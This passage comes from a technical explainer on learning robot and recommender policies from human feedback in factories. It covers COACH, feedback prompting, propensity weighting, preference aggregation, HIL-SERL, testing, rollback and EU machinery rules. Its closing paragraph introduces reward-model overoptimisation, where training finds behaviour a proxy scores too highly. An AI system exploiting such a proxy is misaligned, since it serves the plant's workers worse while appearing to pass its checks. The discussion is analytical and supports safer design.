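Other work finds the same asymmetry. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that slightly underestimating β seems better than overestimating it, although the effect depends on the amount of data. *I Know What You Meant* (2020) similarly proves that, in the worst case, a robot learns the wrong reward if it overestimates a person's abilities and learns nothing if it underestimates them. For example, if a robot assumes that a worker could have steered it perfectly with a 3D mouse, it will mistake the worker's clumsy detour for a preference.

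Lowering β only partly corrects for systematic mistakes. Ghosal and colleagues also simulated people who were short-sighted, noticed only extreme events or were too optimistic about outcomes. Estimating β helped with the first two biases but not with optimism. An optimistic operator may keep pushing a part because they expect it to fit, and the software then infers that they don't mind jams. *Human irrationality* reports that treating systematic errors as noise can be worse than learning nothing, while a model that gets only the type of bias right does significantly better.

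Ghosal and colleagues also tested seven real people, who gave demonstrations with deliberately slippery controls. Estimating β improved learning from the demonstrations but made little difference for comparisons, which people answered almost perfectly. It helped especially when the software could choose between the two kinds of feedback. To calibrate β this way, a plant would have to ask workers to act as if they had a given preference, such as caring only about speed, which the team acknowledges may be difficult.

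Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, set β separately for each answer:

β = 1 / (1 + exp(−k(θ − D)))

D is a language model's estimate of the probability that a bias affected the answer, θ is the value of D at which β equals one half, and k controls how sharply β falls around θ. With θ = 0.5 and k = 10, an answer with D = 0.2 gets a β of 0.95, and one with D = 0.8 gets 0.05. A test on language models used questions with known correct answers and training data in which the biased answer won three times out of four. Models trained with the adjustment chose the unbiased answer more often.

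A worker's preferences can't be checked against a correct answer, so a bias detector on a production line might treat an unusual preference as an error and discard it. Horter and colleagues have a useful rule for judging feedback, which is to consider the answer itself as well as the circumstances in which the person gave it. A system that discounted everything a tired worker reported would also discount a true report of a dangerous handover.

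### Praise as "better than usual"

Even a careful person may praise an action one day and criticise it a month later. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, showed this with people recruited online to train a virtual dog. The dog had to reach a goal quickly without crossing certain squares. In the last of three rounds, it always took a safe but slow detour. What differed was its behaviour in the first two rounds. Participants rated the first step of the detour from −50 to 50:

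| Behaviour in the first two rounds | Average rating of the same step |
|---|---|
| Crossed the forbidden squares | +9.8 |
| Took the detour | −18.3 |
| Took the best route | −10.8 |

People praised the step only when it was an improvement. MacGlashan and colleagues therefore interpret feedback as an estimate of what reinforcement learning calls the advantage:

advantage = value of the action − average value of what the policy would do

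Suppose a worker values a rough handover at 2 points, an acceptable one at 5 and a smooth one at 8, and gives feedback equal to the handover's value minus the robot's average. If 90% of the handovers are rough and 10% acceptable, the average is 2.3 and an acceptable one gets +2.7. Once 90% are smooth and 10% acceptable, the average is 7.7 and an acceptable one gets −2.7. When every handover is smooth, each gets zero. A system that treated praise as a fixed score would wrongly infer that the worker no longer valued smooth handovers.

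COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans), the algorithm they built on this idea, has no reward model and changes the policy directly:

new parameters = old parameters + α × feedback × direction that makes the action more likely

Any praise makes the action more likely and any criticism makes it less likely, with the learning rate α setting the size of the change. If the feedback equals the advantage, the policy approaches a local optimum, meaning a policy that no small change can improve. The person giving feedback can't see the robot's policy and has to estimate it by watching the robot.

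COACH handles late feedback by assuming a fixed delay and by also crediting earlier actions, with less weight the older they are. In a test on a small wheeled robot, the assumed delay was about 0.2 seconds. With ordinary feedback, an action taken one second before the latest one counted about 21% as much. With a special, stronger reward, it counted almost 100% as much, so the trainer could reward a whole sequence of actions at once.

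With COACH, the robot learned five behaviours, such as following a ball, in less than two minutes each. With TAMER, it learned three of the five and tended to forget earlier lessons. In one demonstration, the trainer taught it to stand still by giving many rewards in quick succession. A later single reward for standing still was smaller than TAMER's estimate, so the software lowered the estimate and the robot drove off. The only trainer was one of the study's authors, who used teaching tactics that suit COACH. The tests show how TAMER can fail, but not how often it would fail with ordinary users.

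People give feedback in different ways. *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (2021) notes that TAMER learns a bad policy from people who score only the immediate result of each action, because it assumes their scores already account for later results. Telling workers what the feedback buttons mean may prevent more errors than choosing a more sophisticated algorithm.

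A designer can learn a reward model from comparisons between two recordings, which leave less room for a shifting standard than ratings do, even ratings with R4's adjustable classes. How people compare the recordings still matters. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) tested the assumption that people judge a recording by how far its decisions fall short of the best possible ones, rather than by the sum of its rewards. With human comparisons on a delivery task, this assumption led to near-optimal behaviour more often than the sum-of-rewards assumption when data were scarce. Both worked well with plenty of data.

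People often give less feedback as training goes on, perhaps because they get tired or because good behaviour no longer seems worth praising. The dog experiment lasted only three rounds, so fatigue is unlikely to explain its results, but both causes could contribute over an eight-hour shift. A plant could help to separate them by keeping the robot's policy unchanged for a whole shift. If workers still give less feedback towards the end, the robot's progress during the shift can't be the reason.

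### Prompting people or letting them volunteer

A system can collect more feedback by asking for it. Coroiu and colleagues tested whether asking also produces better feedback. In their virtual-reality workshop, 44 people sorted objects by colour while a humanoid robot brought and removed the crates and two other robots moved about. Participants used a panel to indicate, with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, whether the humanoid robot had kept enough distance from others. Twenty-three participants could open the panel whenever they liked. For the other 21, it appeared after every third crate the robot took to the conveyor belt. The session lasted up to 15 minutes.

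| | Volunteered | Prompted |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 23 | 21 |
| Average responses per person | 5.24 | 9.22 |
| Positive responses | 78% | 93% |

After the session, participants filled in a questionnaire on how safe they had felt. Volunteered feedback tracked these answers better than prompted feedback did (estimated difference in the strength of the relationship 1.0, 95% credible interval from 0.13 to 1.9). There was weaker evidence that volunteered feedback also reflected how close the robot had come to colliding with the person (0.16, from −0.01 to 0.35).

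Multiplying the averages gives about 1.2 thumbs-down per volunteer and 0.6 per prompted participant. Prompted participants gave nearly twice as many responses but apparently only half as many thumbs-down. If nearly every answer is positive, the answers reveal little about who felt unsafe.

The two groups showed no credible difference in mental workload (−0.15, interval −0.78 to 0.48) or in time spent on each response. Coroiu and colleagues conclude that prompting produces more data without extra effort, but the workload interval is wide enough that a moderate difference in either direction remains possible.

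They also name two features of the design that may have made prompted answers more positive. The prompt came as a task was completed, when people may have been pleased with the robot. The robot also stopped automatically within a metre of anyone, so its distance was always technically "sufficient", even if it felt too close. The participants were a convenience sample from the research institute itself, and no robot learned from their feedback.

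The team also excluded four people who gave no feedback. If all four were in the volunteering group, about one in seven of that group gave the system nothing to learn from. A plant could keep a button for complaints, to record problems as they happen, and add a few prompts at random times to reach people who never press the button.

### Cases where the system stayed silent

A tool that recommends repairs learns from acceptances and rejections, but it gets neither when it recommends nothing. *Proactive Service Agents* (Tang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) calls this selective feedback, in which a system that stays silent can't observe whether the person needed help.

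Suppose a plant has 1,000 machine warnings in a month, 200 strong and 800 weak. The tool recommends a repair for every strong warning, and technicians accept 160 of these recommendations, or 80%. It recommends nothing for the weak warnings, although technicians would have accepted 240 of those repairs, or 30%. The tool therefore misses more useful repairs than it recommends. A model that applies the 80% rate to every warning greatly overestimates the need for repairs after weak warnings, while a model that treats a missing recommendation as "no repair needed" estimates that need as zero.

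More months of the same data won't help. The tool has to recommend a repair after some of the weak warnings, chosen at random, and record the probability with which it did so. Inverse-propensity weighting can then correct the log. In the form that Tang and colleagues give, the estimated value of a new policy is

(1/N) × Σ (probability under the new policy / recorded probability) × result

The sum runs over all N logged decisions, and both probabilities refer to the action the tool took. Here, the new policy recommends a repair after every warning, and the result is 1 for an acceptance and 0 otherwise.

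If the tool speaks up after 5% of weak warnings, it makes about 40 more recommendations, and technicians accept about 12 of them. The raw acceptance rate is now 172 out of 240, or 72%. In the weighted sum, each acceptance after a strong warning counts once, and each one after a weak warning counts 1/0.05 = 20 times:

(160 × 1 + 12 × 20) / 1,000 = 0.40

This is the true rate for all 1,000 warnings. Without the random recommendations, the recorded probability for weak warnings would be zero, so there would be no acceptances to multiply. Weighting cannot recover the outcomes of actions that the old system never took.

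Weighting makes the estimate less certain. There are so few acceptances after weak warnings that chance could easily make the number 9 or 15 instead of 12, which would change the estimate to 34% or 46%. *Uncertainty Calibration for Counterfactual Propensity Estimation in Recommendation* (2023) describes a common remedy, which is to divide by the sum of the weights instead of by N. Suppose the tool happens to make 50 random recommendations and technicians accept 15. Dividing by N gives 46%, and dividing by the sum of the weights gives 460/1,200, or 38%.

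Recording the probabilities is much better than guessing them later. *Asymmetric Tri-training for Debiasing Missing-Not-At-Random Explicit Feedback* (2019) points out that the method is guaranteed to be unbiased only with the true probabilities. NPO, the network tool described earlier, already chooses its display threshold partly at random. If it also logged the probability of each threshold, engineers could use the records it already keeps to estimate how people respond to advice it usually withholds.

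Even when the tool chooses its recommendations at random, technicians still choose which ones to answer. If they respond only when they have time, or only when a recommendation annoys them, their answers remain a biased sample. *A Survey on Causal Inference for Recommendation* (2023) concludes that random recommendations cannot remove people's self-selection. To correct for this, the plant would also have to follow up on a random sample of the unanswered recommendations.

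Even complete records of acceptance may favour the wrong advice. *When to Show a Suggestion?* (2023) trained a model on programmers' responses to Copilot, a coding assistant, to predict which suggestions they would accept. The model often gave its highest score to a version with only the first few lines of the solution. Its training data included only suggestions selected for display by Copilot, which may already have been short. A repair tool could similarly learn to recommend tightening a bolt when the machine needs a new bearing.

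The simple formula also assumes that each recommendation is a separate decision. If one repair changes what the machine needs next, the weights multiply along the sequence. Ten decisions with a weight of 2 each give a combined weight of 1,024, so one lucky sequence can dominate the estimate. Random recommendations are therefore most useful for repairs that are independent, cheap and safe. *A Survey on Causal Inference* (2020) describes systems that combine a small randomised data set with a much larger ordinary log, which keeps the number of experiments low.

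### Shifts that disagree

Operators may give careful feedback and still want different things. A pooled model fits one reward function to everyone's feedback and treats their disagreement as noise. If half the workers prefer to receive parts at 90 centimetres and half at 110, the model may give the highest reward to 100, which neither group prefers. Training a separate model for each worker avoids this, but each model has little data, so an accidental rating can change a new worker's settings considerably.

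A hierarchical model is a compromise. It assumes that workers differ but resemble one another, and it moves each person's estimate towards the group average. In a simple version,

estimate = (n × own average + k × group average) / (n + k)

where n is the number of answers from that worker. The constant k is the variance of one worker's answers divided by the variance between workers. Suppose one worker's answers typically vary by 10 centimetres and workers' true preferences by 5, so k = 100/25 = 4. The group average is 100 centimetres, and a new worker's first four answers average 115. The robot should then use 107.5. If the average is still 115 after 36 answers, the estimate is 113.5, and the group hardly matters any more.

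This works badly when workers fall into distinct groups, because the model pulls its estimates for a small group towards those for the majority. *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (2026) instead sorts users into clusters, fits one reward model per cluster and keeps reassigning people as the models improve. In a test with 30 users and 50 pieces of feedback from each, the method grouped people more reliably than methods that began with a separate estimate for every user. *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (2022) represents different aims as a mixture of reward functions, and asks people to rank more than two movements at a time to help distinguish those functions.

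Knowing what everyone wants doesn't settle what to do when they share a setting. Suppose 30 day workers and 10 night workers use a line whose recipe can't change between shifts:

| | Day shift's rating | Night shift's rating | Average per person | Average per shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recipe A | 8 | 3 | 6.75 | 5.5 |
| Recipe B | 6 | 7 | 6.25 | 6.5 |

Recipe A is favoured if every person counts equally, but recipe B is favoured if every shift counts equally or if the rule is to protect whoever is worst off. A pooled model may not follow any of these rules, because it gives the most influence to whoever sends the most feedback.

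Learning rewards from choices with a common β also makes someone who answers consistently seem to care more than someone who makes mistakes. Adding their reward functions together then gives the consistent worker more say. The plant has to decide whose preferences count, and it should do so openly with the workers rather than leave the decision to an engineer's default setting.

Once workers know that their answers affect a shared setting, they have a reason to exaggerate. Suppose five people want the room at 20, 21, 21, 22 and 23 °C, an average of 21.4 °C. If the last one asks for 30 °C, the average rises to 22.8 °C, close to the 23 °C that person wants. The median is 21 °C in both cases. For a single setting, using the median removes the incentive to exaggerate, provided that everyone prefers temperatures closer to their own ideal.

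Honest answers are harder to get when choices have several dimensions. *Eliciting Truthful Feedback for Preference-Based Learning via the VCG Mechanism* (2025) uses payments, an idea from auction theory, to encourage them. Its theory allows β to be unknown and to differ between people, as long as they are somewhat rational. Few plants are likely to pay workers for their views on a handover robot, though, and payments wouldn't remove the fear behind some false answers. The factory workers who were reluctant to report fatigue would have more reason to answer honestly if managers could not see individual reports.

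## Updating the policy while the system runs

Once people have given their feedback, the system still has to act on it, and in a plant the line may be running at the time. A bad update that would cost nothing in a simulator can jam a connector or startle the person beside the arm. The whole loop fits into a few lines:

```
for each decision:
    proposal = policy(state)
    action = permitted action closest to the proposal   (guardrails)
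    log the state, the action, its probability and the policy version
    carry out the action
    if feedback arrives, store it with the action it refers to

for each update:
    fit the reward model to the stored feedback
    train a copy of the policy on the reward model
    test the copy on fixed cases and in shadow operation
    if it passes, release it and keep the old version
    if takeovers or faults then exceed a limit, restore the old version
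```

In shadow operation, the new policy calculates what it would do while the old one keeps control of the machine.

The log has to record what the machine did, which may differ from what the policy proposed. Suppose the policy draws handover speeds at random, 30% of the draws are above a fixed cap of 0.5 metres a second, and the guardrail lowers those to the cap. The worker then sees a speed of exactly 0.5 in 30% of handovers, so the software should log a probability of 0.30 for that speed. If it logged the original draws, it would attribute the worker's reactions to speeds that never occurred, and propensity weighting would use the wrong probabilities. The version number shows which policy people were reacting to, which matters because people used to a clumsy policy can praise a handover that they would criticise after a smooth one.

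### How often to update

Some systems go through the second half of this loop after every response, and others once a month.

| | After each response | Continuous actor-critic learning | Periodic retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| What changes | One score or threshold | The whole policy, in small steps | The reward model and the policy, using all stored data |
| Example | NPO's scores | A robot that learns from takeovers as it works | A repair tool that engineers refit every month |
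| Delay before feedback counts | Seconds | Seconds to minutes | Days to months |
| Reach of one wrong response | One type of situation | Every situation that looks similar to the network | Small, because it is one of thousands |
| Testing before use | Possible in advance, since a score can only show or hide known advice | Possible only once learning stops | Possible for every version |

In actor-critic learning, the actor is the policy and the critic is a second network that predicts the total reward following each action. After every step, the software compares the critic's prediction with a target, which is the reward received plus the discounted prediction for the next step. Suppose the critic gave a movement of the arm a value of 0.60, no reward arrived, and the next movement has a value of 0.80. With a discount factor of γ = 0.95, the target is 0 + 0.95 × 0.80 = 0.76, so training raises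 the first movement's value from 0.60 towards 0.76. The actor then shifts towards actions that the critic values more highly. A reward at the end of a task thus gradually raises the value of the movements that led to it.

A plant can update its policy at several speeds at once, as NPO does with score updates and controlled retraining. Fast score updates hide a nuisance the same day, and slower retraining gives engineers a version they can test.

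### How much one response should count

In NPO's rule, R ← R + η(y − R), the step size η determines how quickly older responses lose their influence on the score. A response has a weight of η when it arrives, η(1 − η) after the next one and η(1 − η)² after that. With η = 0.1, the last 10 responses make up 65% of the score. With η = 0.01, the last 100 make up about as much.

Take again the recommendation that engineers like 80% of the time and override otherwise, in random order. The variance of the responses is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16, and once the score has settled around 0.8, its standard deviation is

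√(η / (2 − η) × 0.16)

At η = 0.1 the standard deviation is about 0.09, which is why NPO can hide good advice by chance. At η = 0.01 it is only 0.03, so a display threshold of 0.7 is three and a half standard deviations away, and this will hardly ever happen.

The smaller step is worse when the engineers change their minds. Suppose new cables make the repair less useful, and the engineers now like it only 30% of the time. On average, the score falls below 0.7 after three responses with η = 0.1 and after 23 with η = 0.01. If the fault comes up 20 times a day, the smaller step delays this drop by one day. If it comes up once a week, the software with the smaller step keeps showing bad advice for more than five months.

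Preferences can also drift slowly. If approval falls by d with each response, the score lags behind by about d/η, and its typical squared error is

η / (2 − η) × 0.16 + (d/η)²

Suppose approval falls by 0.02 a week. With 20 responses a week, d is 0.001, the best step size η is about 0.03, and the typical error is 0.06. With one response a week, the best step size is about 0.2, and the typical error rises to 0.17. Since no choice of η makes up for missing feedback, it helps more to pool the responses for similar machines, ask a few people at random, or reset the scores after a known change such as new tooling.

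A plain average gives the newest of n responses a weight of 1/n, which would be ideal if preferences never changed. After 500 responses, though, each new one moves the average by at most 0.002, so it adapts slowly when preferences change. Systems that retrain on all their stored data have the same problem unless someone removes or discounts the old records.

### Learning on a real arm

*Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes HIL-SERL, an actor-critic system that learns on physical robots using two processes. The actor process moves the arm with the latest policy it has received and sends the learner process a record of what happened. Meanwhile, the learner trains a newer policy and sends it back from time to time, so the arm never waits for a training step.

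The learner keeps two stores of data. One starts with 20 to 30 demonstrations, and the other collects data during training. When an operator takes over with a 3D mouse, the operator's movements go into both stores, while the policy's movements go only into the second. Each training batch draws half its examples from each store, so the demonstrations keep their influence however long the robot practises. This stabilises learning, but if the preferred way of doing the job changes, someone has to replace the demonstrations.

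HIL-SERL takes its reward from a classifier rather than from takeovers. Before training, an operator steers the arm through the task for about five minutes to collect some 200 examples of success and 1,000 of failure. The classifier learns from camera images to tell the two apart, usually with more than 95% accuracy. During training, the robot receives a reward when the classifier detects that the task is complete and zero otherwise, apart from a small penalty for gripper movements in tasks that involve grasping. Takeovers only show the robot ways to complete the task, and they carry no penalty, unlike takeovers in RLIF and GAINS.

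Luo and colleagues compared the results with behavioural cloning on the same amount of human data. These are some of the tasks:

| Task | Training time | Success, cloning | Success, HIL-SERL | Cycle time, cloning | Cycle time, HIL-SERL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inserting a memory card | 1.5 h | 29% | 100% | 8.3 s | 4.8 s |
| Mounting a solid-state drive | 1 h | 79% | 100% | 6.7 s | 3.3 s |
| Picking up and plugging in a USB cable | 2.5 h | 26% | 100% | 13.4 s | 6.7 s |
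| Fitting a car dashboard part with two arms | 2 h | 41% | 100% | 20.3 s | 8.8 s |
| Fitting a timing belt with two arms | 6 h | 2% | 100% | 9.1 s | 7.2 s |

These results are impressive, and the timing belt is especially hard to handle with conventional programming. They cover speed and completion but not comfort. In HIL-SERL's handover task, one robot arm passes an object to another.

Luo and colleagues advise operators to make short, specific corrections and otherwise let the robot explore. If an operator repeatedly takes over for a long stretch and finishes the task, the critic learns from episodes in which success follows the robot's mistakes. It then overestimates the value of the situations those mistakes led to, which can make learning unstable. Operators under time pressure on a production line will be tempted to take over in this way.

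### Force limits and a smaller problem

Stranghöner, Hartmann and colleagues (2025), in *SHaRe-RL*, built on HIL-SERL to insert an industrial connector with 0.2 to 0.4 millimetres of clearance. An engineer first divides the job into steps. Scripts handle the approach, the coarse alignment and the return to the start, and the robot learns only the insertion. The policy controls three degrees of freedom, two directions of movement and one rotation, instead of the six in the unstructured version. The operator's 3D mouse is limited to the same three. The reward again comes from a success classifier, trained on 20 successful and 20 failed demonstrations.

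The force limit shrinks when the arm touches something. For each direction of movement,

limit = F_max × (a + (1 − a) × exp(−F/θ))

where F is the contact force that the sensor has just measured and F_max is 30 newtons. The constants a and θ determine where the limit settles, which in these experiments was 5 newtons. Suppose a = 0.12 and θ = 1.7, and the arm pushes on a rigid stop with the full 30 newtons. The next limits are 3.6, 6.8, 4.1 and 6.0 newtons, and they go on closing in on 5. The formula must not react too sharply around that point. With a = 0.10 and θ adjusted to match, the limit would keep swinging back and forth.

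In 20 collision tests with a commanded force of 20 newtons, the measured force took an average of 0.3 seconds to settle within 1 newton of the target. That protects a connector well, but the peak force during those 0.3 seconds matters for a finger, and nobody has shown that this limit is enough to protect people.

After three hours of training, SHaRe-RL inserted the connector in all 20 attempts, averaging 3.5 seconds compared with the skilled operator's 4.5. HIL-SERL succeeded 65% of the time, and a version that copied the operator within the same scripted structure reached 80%. SHaRe-RL's success rate was 45% without takeovers and 35% without takeovers or demonstrations. Stranghöner and colleagues trained each method twice, on one laboratory robot, so the exact percentages are uncertain. The comparison with HIL-SERL mainly shows the value of an engineer's knowledge of the process, since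 both systems received the same kind of human help.

HIL-SERL did far worse in another laboratory. In *ReF-HIL*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) adapted the public code to their robot and tested it on five tasks, including gear assembly and plug insertion. It succeeded in 0% to 16.7% of attempts, and HG-DAgger, which only copies corrections, did better on all five tasks. Their method, ReF-HIL, first reached 90% success after 18 to 63 minutes of training and finished at 91.7% to 100%.

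ReF-HIL treats a human takeover as a judgement on the robot's preceding actions. It trains the critic to rank up to ten of those actions below the one a human would probably have taken, alongside an ordinary reward for success and a penalty for each step. It also learns a "fence" around human actions. The policy can choose whichever action inside the fence has the highest predicted value, but outside it the predicted value falls with distance from the human-like action. The fence helped on four tasks, but on gear assembly, removing it raised the success rate from 95% to 100% and halved the time.

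The reported spread in ReF-HIL's results comes from repeated tests of the same trained policies, so it doesn't show how much results would vary between training runs. A competitor's adaptation of a complicated system may also miss details that its inventors would have got right. But a plant that buys such a system will be adapting it too, so it should expect less at first than the 100% in the HIL-SERL table, which the system's own developers achieved.

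All three systems also need an attentive operator throughout training, which Stranghöner and colleagues call a key remaining challenge. Elguea-Aguinaco, Aguirre-Ortuzar and colleagues (2025), in *Novel automated interactive reinforcement learning framework with a constraint-based supervisor*, replaced the operator with a program in a task where a person and a robot take a product apart. Engineers write rules about the order, timing and limits of each step, and the program uses them to reward and correct the robot. The robots succeeded at least 95% of the time in simulation and 90% in reality. This saves hours of supervision, but the rules are a hand-designed proxy, and the robot learns nothing about workers' wishes that the engineers didn't already know.

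### Steering by comparisons

Wang, Xu and Jones (2025), in *Human-in-the-loop*, designed a controller that needs neither a success classifier nor a rating. At every time step it asks whether things are better or worse than at the previous step. To set a room temperature, it would work like this:

1. Start from the current setting u, say 21.0 °C, and add a random test move of size δ, up or down. With δ = 0.5, the controller tries 21.5 °C or 20.5 °C.
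2. Ask the occupant to compare the result with the previous one.
3. Move u by η/(2δ) in the direction of the test move if the answer is "better", and in the opposite direction if it is "worse".

With η = 0.1, each answer moves u by 0.1 degrees. If the controller tries 21.5 °C and the occupant says "better", u becomes 21.1 °C. If it tries 20.5 °C and the occupant says "worse", u also becomes 21.1 °C. The previous temperature also included a random test move, so some answers are misleading, but these errors cancel out over many steps.

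The controller acts on a plant that is still changing. The room may not yet have reached 21.5 °C when the occupant answers, and a controller that trusts such answers could overshoot or even become unstable. Wang and colleagues prove that theirs stays stable and ends up near the best setting, provided that three conditions hold:

- The plant settles by itself at any constant setting, and does so quickly.
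- People's answers follow the noisy-choice model or a similar curve.
- Discomfort has a single minimum and rises around it like the sides of a bowl (strong convexity), with a limit on how steep the sides become.

The stability proof requires the room to settle quickly between questions. If a single temperature describes the room, and a fraction c of any deviation remains when the controller asks the next question, the proof works only if 2c² is less than 1, so c must be below about 0.71. If the room needs ten hours to close 63% of a temperature gap, the controller would have to wait about three and a half hours between questions, and the occupant would have to compare the current temperature with the temperature that long ago. A fast heating loop underneath the controller would shorten the wait.

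The conditions on discomfort conflict if taken literally. The required bowl shape gets steeper without end, so its steepness has a limit only within a bounded range of settings, and the algorithm does not keep settings within such a range. The proof also uses η as the length of each move, but the actual length is η/(2δ). The two are equal when δ = 0.5, as in the first simulation. A smaller δ would annoy an occupant less, but the setting would fluctuate more around the best value than the proof allows for.

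The controller has been tested only in simulation. In 20 runs with a simple plant, it overshot more when the plant was slower. In another 20, it brought a simulated building close to the most comfortable temperature, but only when η and δ were carefully tuned. A standard comfort formula supplied the answers in place of a person, and because its discomfort curve is not convex everywhere, the theorem doesn't cover this test. The method needs an answer at every time step, and few people would keep answering for long.

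### Exploring near people

A system has to vary its behaviour to learn which variations people prefer. An actor-critic policy often does this by drawing each action at random from a normal distribution centred on the action it currently estimates to be best. At ten actions a second, an eight-hour shift contains 288,000 draws, so an action with a probability of one in 10,000 will occur about 29 times on average. The policy therefore can't be the only safeguard against a robot arm hitting someone, and separate safety limits have to cover exploratory actions too.

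Within the guardrails, the designer can decide what the robot may vary and when. It might start a handover half a second earlier or a few centimetres lower when a worker is within reach, and it can try new paths when the cell is empty. The worker should also know that the robot is experimenting, because an arm that moves slightly differently each time is hard to anticipate, and the resulting unease would distort the feedback.

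Another safeguard is to avoid actions whose effects the system can't predict confidently. *A Safe and Data-efficient Model-based Reinforcement Learning System for HVAC Control* (Ding, An and colleagues, 2024) presents CLUE, a heating and cooling controller that predicts how a building will respond to each plan and estimates how uncertain that prediction is. It discards plans if the prediction for their first action is too uncertain, and penalises uncertainty in the rest. If no plan is left, a conventional default controller takes over. Ding and colleagues set the uncertainty threshold by testing it on past data before the controller acts.

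In simulations of a five-zone office in three cities, CLUE needed seven days of data and had about 12% fewer comfort violations than comparable learning controllers, with similar energy savings. The team reports that learning by trial and error alone took the equivalent of 5,200 days. However, CLUE estimates uncertainty only about temperatures, not about what the occupants want. A system that learns its reward from people would need a similar check on the reward model, so that it acts cautiously on a preference inferred from two thermostat overrides.

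### Testing, releasing and rolling back

HIL-SERL and SHaRe-RL train policies on real equipment, but their success rates were measured after the policies had stopped changing. A plant can likewise train a policy during a supervised period, then freeze and test it before using it in production. If the policy keeps learning after the test, it is no longer the version that was tested.

Engineers can compare versions of the policy by running each one on the same test cases. These should include rare and unpleasant situations, such as a hand in the gripper's path, an empty tray or an upside-down part, and each needs a range of acceptable actions. Engineers have to keep the cases out of the training data. They should also add a case whenever something goes wrong in operation, so that a later update can't bring the same fault back unnoticed. Rules like those in Elguea-Aguinaco and colleagues' automatic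 supervisor could check whether the policy's actions are acceptable.

A perfect score on a short test is weak evidence of a low failure rate. SHaRe-RL succeeded in 20 out of 20 attempts, but a true failure rate of up to 14% is still compatible with that result at 95% confidence. Showing at the same confidence that fewer than 1% of attempts fail would take 299 successes in a row. At 3.5 seconds each, those attempts would take less than 20 minutes, plus the time to reset the connector, so there is little reason to stop at 20 for quick tasks.

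Shadow operation exposes the new policy to realistic situations without the risk of letting it act. It suits recommendation tools well, because engineers can compare what the new version would have advised with what the technician did. With a robot arm, it works only for a moment at a time, because once the new policy would have moved differently from the old one, the rest of the recording no longer shows what would have happened. Shadow operation also doesn't show how workers would have reacted to actions they never saw.

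*From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* (Haghighat Damavandi, Papurello and colleagues, 2026) describes a gradual rollout in which a software model of the building at first only monitors it, while the existing system continues to control it. In a later stage, the model suggests temperature settings, and the existing control loops carry them out. Rollback is simple because the loops still work if someone switches the model off.

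After releasing a new policy, the plant needs a rule for when to restore the old one. Suppose workers take over in 2% of handovers under the old policy, and the plant restores it if there are six or more takeovers in the first 100 handovers under the new one. If the new policy is no worse, this rule will raise a false alarm about 1.5% of the time. If the new policy has tripled the takeover rate to 6%, the rule will detect the increase only 56% of the time. The plant should therefore keep counting beyond 100 handovers, and release the new policy to one robot or one shift first. A dangerous movement should trigger a rollback immediately, regardless of the takeover count.

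A complete rollback restores the reward model, scores and thresholds along with the old policy, and sets aside the suspect feedback until someone has reviewed it. If the learner keeps the data and reward model that produced the bad policy, it may learn the same fault again. Workers also need to know when a new policy starts and when the old one returns. After a rollback, those who have spent a week getting used to an earlier handover may reach for a part that is not there yet.

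### Machinery rules and the robot safety standard

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), the Machinery Regulation, applies from 20 January 2027 and replaces a directive from 2006. Its strictest rule on "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" covers components that use machine learning with such behaviour to ensure a safety function. These components are on a short list of high-risk products, and according to the European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products*, an independent body must assess everything on that list. A machine with such a system built in also needs this assessment, but only for that system.

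Whether this requirement applies to the handover robot depends on what keeps the worker safe. If a separate controller enforces fixed limits whatever the policy proposes, the learned policy plausibly performs no safety function and the machine can avoid the requirement. If the designer relies on the policy itself to keep the robot at a safe distance, the requirement probably applies. Avoiding it is a strong practical reason to use such guardrails.

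Other provisions cover adaptive machines more generally. The manufacturer's risk assessment must include foreseeable hazards from the intended evolution of the machine's behaviour, including behaviour it learns later if the learning was part of the design. Where relevant, the machine must respond appropriately to people, including to their gestures and facial expressions, and tell operators what it is going to do and why in a way they can understand. Manufacturers must also minimise discomfort, fatigue and stress, and avoid letting the machine set the pace of work. A robot that learns to speed up whenever nobody objects could easily conflict with these requirements.

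An update can also count as a "substantial modification", which the Machinery Regulation defines as a physical or digital change that the manufacturer did not foresee or plan, that creates a new hazard or increases a risk, and that makes certain new protective measures necessary. Manufacturers therefore have a reason to describe in advance what the system may learn and within what limits. The definitions do not cover "self-evolving", so it is less clear how the rules treat a model that engineers retrain every month and freeze in between.

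In the summer of 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, took machinery out of the directly applicable high-risk rules of the AI Act. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) explains that the Machinery Regulation is now the main framework for AI that performs a safety function in a machine. *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* reproduces the amendments, which require the European Commission to add equivalent AI requirements to the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. Until then, manufacturers may rely on standards written for the AI Act. The amendments don't change the Machinery Regulation's starting date of January 2027 or its list of high-risk products.

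Ståhl and Romani (2026), in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers*, object that this leaves workers' safeguards uncertain for two years, because standards can't create protections that the law doesn't guarantee. They imagine a forklift whose AI braking system fails to recognise a person and leaves no record of why. Independent assessment of self-evolving safety components will apply from January 2027, which partly answers this criticism. But the requirements still to come include logs, monitoring after sale and reporting of serious incidents, which are especially important for machines that keep learning after they leave the factory.

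The main safety standard for robots is ISO 10218, revised in 2025. One part covers the robot itself, and the other covers the finished application, including the gripper, the workpiece and the surrounding cell. The revision incorporated earlier guidance on collaborative robots, which sets separate limits on contact force and pressure for each region of the human body. Both limits are needed because the same 5 newtons produce much higher pressure through the edge of a gear than through a padded gripper. If the policy can learn new paths and speeds, the people responsible for the application must show that the limits hold for every movement the guardrails permit, not just those the robot made during the inspection.

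## What happens when a policy is optimised against inferred approval

A new policy can pass its tests, draw few takeovers and still serve the plant worse than the old one. A reward model is a proxy, as parts per hour was in the gear example, and it is reliable only for behaviour similar to what people have judged. Training searches for whatever the model scores highest, and the harder it searches, the more likely it is to find behaviour that the model scores too highly.

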